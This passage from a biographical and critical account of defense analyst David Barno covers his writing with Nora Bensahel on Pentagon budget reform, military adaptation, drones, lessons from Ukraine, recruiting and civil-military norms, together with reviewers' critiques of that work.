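The congressional committee failed, and the automatic cuts took effect in March 2013. A few weeks earlier, at *The Presidential Inbox*, a Council on Foreign Relations panel, Barno had put the chance of the cuts at over 90 percent. Dov Zakheim, a former Pentagon comptroller, repeated Donnelly's point at the same panel, asking whether anyone had expected to fight in Afghanistan or had foreseen Iraq's attack on Kuwait. Barno compared the Pentagon to a 1985 Oldsmobile that leaks more oil every day, whose owner keeps buying oil when he should overhaul the engine. This was a good argument for reform, but it did not address Zakheim's concern about how large an army the next unexpected war would require.

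### Waste and its defenders

Barno, Bensahel and colleagues argued in a 2012 budget report, *Sustainable Pre-eminence*, that the United States could remain the strongest military power on a smaller budget if the services relied on one another more and the Pentagon employed fewer headquarters staff, civilians and contractors. An Air & Space Forces Magazine article, *Think Tank Calls for Pentagon Reform*, compared their proposals to those Donald Rumsfeld had made before September 2001.

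In *The 7 Deadly Sins of Defense Spending* (CNAS, 2013), Barno and Bensahel estimated Pentagon savings that total $340 billion to $490 billion over ten years. Cutting overhead would save $100 billion to $200 billion, and changes in weapons buying would save $50 billion to $100 billion, though they admitted that the weapons savings would be hard to measure. The rest would come from health care ($64 billion), better purchasing of ordinary goods and services ($46 billion), retirement ($38 billion), slower pay growth ($25 billion), and surplus bases (up to $17 billion).

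Only 17 percent of those who served received a pension, because most left before the required twenty years. In one of their most detailed proposals, Barno and Bensahel called for giving new recruits retirement accounts with government contributions that they could keep after four years. Congress later adopted a mixed system, with a smaller pension and a savings account, for people who joined from 2018 on.

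Some critics preferred to close bases overseas instead of at home. Barno and Bensahel answered that the Pentagon had been closing foreign bases for two decades and still had about 20 percent too many domestic ones. Members of Congress tend to protect bases in their own districts, and at the launch Barno mainly blamed Congress for the surplus bases and the rising cost of pay and health care. He blamed the Pentagon for the other four problems. He complained that he did not see the secretary of defense or the chairman of the Joint Chiefs "working the Hill". He told Time's *Defense Dweebs Rule!* that the service chiefs should spend three days together in the mountains of West Virginia and come back with a common position. He thought that at their usual meetings each chief mostly defended his own service's share.

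### Generals as managers

In October 2013 Barno, Bensahel and two CNAS researchers, Kelley Sayler and Katherine Kidder, argued in *Building Better Generals* that twelve years of war had produced commanders who knew tactics well but had little experience of running a huge organization. Management posts made up 65 percent of Army jobs for one-star generals and 92 percent for four-star generals, according to figures quoted in *need fewer warriors, more managers* (2013), a blog post on the report. Barno's own career fits the pattern, since the Army had put him, a Ranger, in charge of its installations.

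The team proposed labeling posts for two- and three-star officers "operational" or "enterprise", with different training for each, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Think Tank Calls for Building Better Generals*. Future war commanders would take a new course in strategy and political-military skills, and future managers would attend business schools or executive courses. Senior officers would stay longer in each job, and even three- and four-star generals would have performance reviews.

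Rich Ganske, an Air Force bomber pilot, liked several of these ideas but thought they fixed "the wrong problem". In *Guest Post* (Ganske), he objected that Barno and his colleagues concentrated on officers who were already generals and said too little about how the services develop younger ones. His best evidence came from a sidebar in their own report, which said that chief executives of successful companies spend at least a quarter of their time developing subordinates. His objection has merit, because an officer usually serves for more than twenty years before becoming a general, and a course taken after that can only do so much to change old habits. But the two approaches are compatible, and the Pentagon can label a post more easily than it can create a new culture of mentoring.

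### American University and Johns Hopkins

Barno and Bensahel left CNAS in 2015 for American University's School of International Service in Washington. Barno taught undergraduates and graduate students there as a Distinguished Practitioner in Residence. American University's *David Barno* lists his subjects as military operations, the changing character of conflict, leader development, and civil-military issues (relations between the armed forces and civilian society and government). The Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, made both of them nonresident senior fellows.

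In March 2015 the secretary of defense appointed Barno to the Reserve Forces Policy Board, which advises the Pentagon on the National Guard and reserves. Barno, who had proposed relying more on reservists, joined a subcommittee on keeping the skills they had gained in recent wars. He has also worked part-time for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that does research for the government.

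Since 2018 Barno has taught strategic studies, roughly the study of how states use military force for political ends, at the Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies (SAIS). Bensahel also teaches there, and the two have taught classes together, including the one in which he gave his account of Grenada.

Most biographies, including War on the Rocks' *David Barno*, call him a Visiting Professor of Strategic Studies and a senior fellow at the school's Merrill Center. ScholarLink's *Dr. David Barno*, a 2026 listing for prospective students, calls him a Professor of Practice, which is Bensahel's title. He may have changed titles, but the listing is weak evidence of that because it also includes the admission requirements for a doctorate in pathobiology.

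## Writing with Nora Bensahel on how militaries change

Since 2015 Barno and Bensahel have written a column, Strategic Outpost, for War on the Rocks, an online magazine about defense and foreign policy. Many of the columns are about military adaptation, in which a force responds to what it encounters during a war by changing how it fights, equips itself or is led. Oxford University Press published their book on the subject, *Adaptation Under Fire*, in 2020.

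### Adaptation Under Fire

Barno and Bensahel start from the premise that nobody can reliably predict the next war. They quote Robert Gates, a former secretary of defense, on America's record of predicting wars since Vietnam: "We have never once gotten it right." Every military therefore enters a war with some wrong ideas, and much depends on how quickly it corrects them. The British review *#WavellReviews 'Adaptation under Fire'*, from Wavell Room, explains that they call the difference between the predicted war and the real one the adaptation gap. Barno and Bensahel ask whether American forces are adaptable enough to close it.

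Barno and Bensahel distinguish adaptation from innovation. According to Marlow's Australian Army review, which shares the title of their book, *Adaptation Under Fire*, a military that innovates has plenty of time but few resources, while one that adapts has the resources but little time. Barno and Bensahel judge adaptation in three areas (doctrine, technology and leadership) and first test this framework on the wars of the twentieth century.

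In one of their cases on doctrine, Barno and Bensahel compare Israel and Egypt in the Yom Kippur War of October 1973. The Israelis relied on tank attacks with little infantry or artillery support, and in the first three days Egyptian infantry with portable guided missiles destroyed many of the tanks near the Suez Canal. Within days, Israeli commanders were using artillery and machine guns to force the missile crews to take cover, and had put infantry back alongside the tanks. Their forces crossed the canal on the night of 15 October. The Egyptians had rehearsed their own crossing in great detail and it succeeded, but on 14 October they advanced beyond the cover of their air defenses and lost around 250 tanks. Egypt arguably had the better doctrine on the first day, and Barno and Bensahel stress how much initiative mattered after that.

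Barno and Bensahel include the M4 Sherman, the main American tank of the Second World War, among their examples of failed adaptation. Its standard 75mm gun could not penetrate the front armor of the German Panther. Crews piled sandbags on their hulls, and a sergeant devised steel teeth that let tanks cut through the hedgerows of Normandy. The Army's leaders adapted much more slowly. Many doubted the need for a heavier tank, and the first twenty M26 Pershings reached Europe only in January 1945. Marlow describes the case as a failure of the institution rather than the soldiers. Historians still argue about it, because the Sherman was reliable, easy to ship and available in huge numbers.

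One risk with cases like these is that anyone who already knows the result can easily call the winner adaptable. The Sherman case is useful partly because the Americans adapted badly and still won the war.

### Iraq and Afghanistan

Most of the book is about Iraq and Afghanistan, where Barno and Bensahel found that soldiers and junior commanders adapted well but the institution above them did not. Greenwald's (2021) review, *Adaptation Under Fire*, in the military journal Joint Force Quarterly, gives the fullest list of their examples. Apache helicopter crews in Afghanistan changed their tactics to support troops in close combat. Colonels H.R. McMaster in Tal Afar and Sean MacFarland in Ramadi applied counterinsurgency methods before the Army published its 2006 manual. In an earlier example, from Grenada, Ranger captain John Abizaid changed his company's plan under fire. Twenty years later,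 Abizaid chose Barno for the command in Kabul.

The Army and Marines were slow to accept the MRAP, a heavy truck built to survive roadside bombs. The Army also kept its own intelligence software even though many units preferred a commercial system from Palantir. The main institutional success was the counterinsurgency manual, which General David Petraeus produced by bypassing the bureaucracy.

Barno and Bensahel write that leadership "may be the most important factor affecting wartime adaptability". Their evidence supports this, since McMaster and MacFarland changed their methods without waiting for new doctrine. Barno had done the same in Kabul. They blame two theater commanders: General George Casey, who led the coalition in Iraq from 2004 to 2007, and General David McKiernan, who commanded in Afghanistan in 2008 and 2009. In their view, neither understood his war well enough to change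 his strategy. In McKiernan's partial defense, he had asked for many more troops and Washington was slow to send them.

The book is therefore harsh about the war Barno once ran, but McKiernan took command three years after Barno left. The book also counts the provincial reconstruction teams, which Barno greatly expanded, among the successes. In *Adaptation under Fire*, an Air University review, Air Force captain Kennedy finds the criticism of top commanders "especially convincing" because Barno had been one. Barno knew the job, but he also had a reputation to protect. Neither Kennedy nor Greenwald mentions any judgment in the book on Barno's own nineteen months in command. Kennedy also writes that the United States took years to adopt a successful counterinsurgency strategy, which is hard to reconcile with Barno's belief that he had a sound one by early 2004.

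### Recommendations and reviewers

Barno and Bensahel want the military to add adaptability to its official principles of war. Under their proposals, large exercises would include more free play, in which the opposing side does not follow a script, and troops would practice with their networks and satellite links cut. All new equipment would have to work under those conditions. The Pentagon would hold a yearly competition in rapid adaptation. The services would rate officers on adaptability in performance reviews and send more of them to civilian graduate schools.

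Greenwald, a former dean of the Joint Forces Staff College, objects to the book's treatment of military schools. Barno and Bensahel want the schools to be more demanding and to fail weak students. Greenwald answers that the Joint Advanced Warfighting School, where he teaches, already assesses its students more than forty times and routinely fails colonels. He also rejects the comparison with elite graduate programs such as the one at Johns Hopkins, where Barno and Bensahel teach. Its students are about 26 years old and carefully selected, while the war colleges must educate almost 600 senior officers a year. Each side is defending its own kind of school, but Greenwald is right that the two kinds serve different purposes. He still agrees that better military education would help officers adapt.

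Kennedy thinks the book's "biggest flaw" is that it deals mainly with the Army and land wars, although there are good examples of adaptation at sea and in the air. Barno and Bensahel do cover air, space and cyberspace in a chapter on future war, but they argue that control of land and people will still decide most wars. That explains their focus on land, but it does not make their findings apply to a navy, which may have to keep the wrong ships for thirty years after buying them, whereas a battalion commander can change his patrols in a week.

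### Artificial intelligence and drones

According to New Books Network, which interviews authors, Barno and Bensahel argue in the chapter on future war that adaptation will matter more as great powers compete again and technology changes faster. They had made much of this case two years earlier in *War in the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2018). They took the title phrase from Klaus Schwab, the founder of the World Economic Forum, who used it for the blending of digital, physical and biological technologies since about 2000. Barno and Bensahel warned that American combat experience might mislead officers, since no military had fought a war with these technologies.

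Barno and Bensahel expected artificial intelligence to speed up operations so much that people might have to leave the decision cycle. They wrote that letting machines decide to kill was "fraught with moral peril" but might become necessary for survival on the battlefield. They did not explain how a commander could tell that such a machine was reliable, or who would answer for its mistakes. They mentioned in one sentence that leading figures in the field had warned about the dangers of unconstrained development, but did not discuss broader questions of AI safety, such as whether developers can keep control of their systems. They returned to AI briefly in 2022 and predicted that it would make troops easier to find by detecting subtle patterns in their movements.

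Barno and Bensahel have written far more about drones. In 2018 they followed the defense analyst T.X. Hammes in predicting that swarms of cheap drones would favor the defender, and wanted the Pentagon to buy fewer "exquisite" weapons. The war in Ukraine made them more insistent. In *Learning from Real Wars* (2023), they argued that drones had taken over the "air littoral", the airspace between the ground and the altitudes where most crewed aircraft fly. Grieco and Bremer had already written about the air littoral in an Army journal in the winter of 2021–22.

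In January 2024 a one-way attack drone killed three American soldiers at Tower 22, a base in Jordan. In *Drones, the Air Littoral, and the Looming Irrelevance*, Barno and Bensahel (2024) wrote that the attack ended almost seventy years of unbroken American air superiority, and they accused the Air Force of doing the least of any service about the threat. They cited an estimate by Hammes that buying and operating one F-35A fighter costs at least $460 million, the price of 16,000 Chinese Sunflower drones at $30,000 each, though dividing the two figures gives about 15,300. The comparison is uneven because it includes decades of fuel and repairs for the aircraft but only the purchase price of the drones. Still, a much smaller number of drones would exhaust most air defenses.

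Lucas (2024), an Air Force officer, replied in *The Drone Dilemma and the U.S. Air Force* that a one-way drone is more like a missile than an aircraft. If such weapons count, the streak ended in February 1991, when an Iraqi Scud missile killed 27 American service members in Saudi Arabia. He also argued that the Army has had the main responsibility for protecting particular sites since 1956. Lucas is right about the streak. On the larger question he comes close to agreeing with Barno and Bensahel, since he thinks swarms of drones may have made the old division of duties obsolete. The pair's column had some effect on the debate. *From the Editor* (2024), the introduction to an issue of an Air University journal, credits them with raising the question of where the Air Force itself is going.

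### Lessons from Ukraine

Four months after the Russian invasion, Barno and Bensahel (2022) argued in *The Other Big Lessons That the U.S. Army Should Learn from Ukraine* that the Army should put Europe ahead of Asia, accept that it can no longer hide large formations, question its use of helicopters, practice fighting on after heavy losses, and train more foreign forces. They noted that Russia had reportedly lost more than 170 helicopters in four months, while the United States had lost fewer than 75 in combat during two decades in Iraq and Afghanistan. In February 2024, the Army canceled its planned reconnaissance helicopter after spending $2 billion on it, because drones could do the work more cheaply.

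Some of these ideas dated back to at least 2016. That year Barno and Bensahel wrote *The Future of the Army*, a report for the Atlantic Council, and argued that the Army should practice rebuilding shattered units and creating new ones. They also wanted a plan for rapid expansion and a stronger Individual Ready Reserve, a pool of former soldiers whom the Army can recall. By 2022 they saw little progress. The Army had issued new doctrine on replacing losses only the year before, its first since 1992, and they had heard that it seldom practiced this in major exercises.

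In *The Illusion of Readiness* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), Michael Brown and Matt Kaplan wrote that some American military leaders had played down Ukraine's relevance to a war in the Pacific, then quoted Barno and Bensahel's warning, from the 2022 column, about "learning the wrong lessons entirely". The column only partly supports this. Barno and Bensahel did warn that the Army might ignore lessons that threatened its doctrine and investments, but they accused no leader of playing down the war. The one leader they discussed at length, Army Secretary Christine Wormuth, had publicly listed lessons from it, which they called worthy but incomplete. The Pacific was also not their main concern, since they thought the Army was already giving it too much attention.

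Brown and Kaplan also joined phrases from two separate sentences and wrote "Washington" where the original refers to the Army. Still, they agree with Barno and Bensahel on the main point, that the American military is adapting too slowly.

*Learning from Real Wars* added the war in Gaza to the evidence. Barno and Bensahel urged the Army to prepare for fighting in large cities, and claimed that American forces had not fought in a major urban center since 1968. That claim is hard to reconcile with Baghdad in 2003, or with their own praise for MacFarland in Ramadi. Their argument about private companies was stronger. Ukraine's military depended on Elon Musk's Starlink satellites for internet access, and they thought Washington could do little if he switched it off.

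### The all-volunteer force

In *When America's All-Volunteer Force Loses a War*, Barno and Bensahel (2021) called Afghanistan the first clear defeat of the all-volunteer force that replaced the draft in 1973. They quoted the four sentences of the Warrior Ethos, without mentioning any part Barno had in it, and wrote that the evacuation of Kabul had violated all four. They feared that veterans would blame civilians for the defeat, as some had after Vietnam, and come to see themselves as morally superior to the society they served. They recommended a candid study of the military's own mistakes over twenty years.

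They also called the execution of the withdrawal "clearly a military responsibility", but civilians shared the blame because the White House set the deadline and the State Department decided when to order the evacuation.

In 2022 the Army missed its recruiting goal by 15,000, or a quarter. Barno and Bensahel (2023), in *Addressing the U.S. Military Recruiting Crisis*, described two parts of the problem. The share of young Americans who met the entry standards had fallen from 29 to 23 percent, largely because the pandemic had worsened test scores, obesity and mental health. The share who would consider serving had fallen from 13 to 9 percent. Army officials feared that the active force could drop to 445,000 without anyone deciding to cut it. In 2011, Barno and his CNAS co-authors had rated a budget with a larger Army than that as high-risk.

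Barno and Bensahel wanted the other services to copy an Army course that coaches applicants who narrowly miss the academic or fitness standards. More than 92 percent of its first students, almost 3,000 people, had gone on to basic training. They also wanted to admit single parents, overlook light marijuana use in the past, and accept people on common psychiatric medication if a doctor vouched for them. A weakness of the last idea is that an applicant's own doctor may know little about military life and want to help the patient. To interest more people in serving, they proposed trying harder to recruit women and opening more junior officer training programs in high schools. Over half of young Americans lived in states where no more than a tenth of public high schools had such a program.

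The volunteer force had not reached its "breaking point", though Barno and Bensahel had thought it might have. The Army met a reduced recruiting goal in 2024 and a higher one in 2025. A preparatory course the two had praised supplied about a quarter of the Army's recruits in 2024.

Eighteen days after the column appeared, Barno testified to a House subcommittee about whether progressive policies were harming the military. The transcript, the House Oversight Committee's *Ensuring Force Readiness* (2023), shows that the Democrats had invited him and that the other three witnesses were critics of the Pentagon's diversity programs. Brent Sadler of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, said that COVID and the economy did not explain the shortfall and that it correlated with a greater emphasis on diversity. Jeremy Hunt, who chaired a veterans' group, accepted that low unemployment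 and obesity mattered but wanted to discuss what the Pentagon could control.

In his written testimony, Barno (2023) replied that no data linked "wokeism" to recruiting or combat readiness. He recalled attending a session on race relations in his first weeks at West Point in 1972, when Richard Nixon was president and racial violence was breaking out in barracks and aboard ships. He argued that such training had helped build the volunteer force.

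Sadler's case was weak, since the pandemic and the diversity programs came at about the same time. But Barno was also more certain than his evidence allowed. In the column, he and Bensahel had written that the causes of the crisis were almost impossible to rank, and had cited a survey in which nearly half of Republicans named "woke" practices as a reason for losing confidence in the military. The survey didn't show that anyone had refused to enlist, but it was some evidence. Barno also told the subcommittee, without offering figures, that talk of a "woke" military was itself driving recruits away.

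### Planning for a long war

In 2023 Barno and Bensahel dismissed a peacetime draft, saying that Democrats, Republicans and independents all opposed one. In *America is Not Prepared for a Protracted War* (2024), they said the country must seriously consider a draft for a long war against China, Russia or several enemies at once. Army doctrine assumes 24,000 casualties a month in a major war, or 144,000 in six months. They cited a best-case estimate that a draft would take more than six months to produce 100,000 recruits, who would then need at least twelve weeks of training. The gap is alarming even though some of the wounded would return to duty and about a million reservists would go first.

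Barno and Bensahel also worried about ammunition. Before 2022 the United States made 14,000 155mm artillery shells a month, while Ukraine later fired as many as 8,000 a day. At that rate, even a month of the planned output, 70,000 to 80,000 shells, would last about ten days. Supplies would also have to cross oceans on commercial ships, and the Navy has too few vessels to escort them. A cyberattack on the power grid could lead governors to demand the return of National Guard troops the president had sent overseas.

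In 2011, Barno proposed a smaller Army, and critics warned him about unexpected ground wars. He and Bensahel later called the Army "profoundly undersized" for fighting two major land powers at once. That view is closer to his critics' position, though the war in Ukraine was a good reason to change his mind.

### The military profession

On 21 February 2025 the Trump administration dismissed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other senior officers without explanation. In *Rough Seas Ahead*, Barno and Bensahel (2025) called the dismissals a serious assault on the norms between civilian leaders and the military. They accepted that the administration had the legal authority to dismiss the officers, and quoted the political scientist Peter Feaver's principle that civilian leaders have the right to be wrong.

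Barno and Bensahel's advice was mainly for junior and mid-career officers. They urged these officers to stay if they still believed in the profession, keep their political opinions private, and decide in advance what they would not do. An officer told to lie to Congress, for example, might have no choice but to resign. Barno and Bensahel admitted that American officers have little tradition of resigning in protest and might face prosecution for refusing an order. Most new officers also owe several years of service and cannot simply leave.

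In June 2026 this was still the latest column on War on the Rocks' list of the pair's work.
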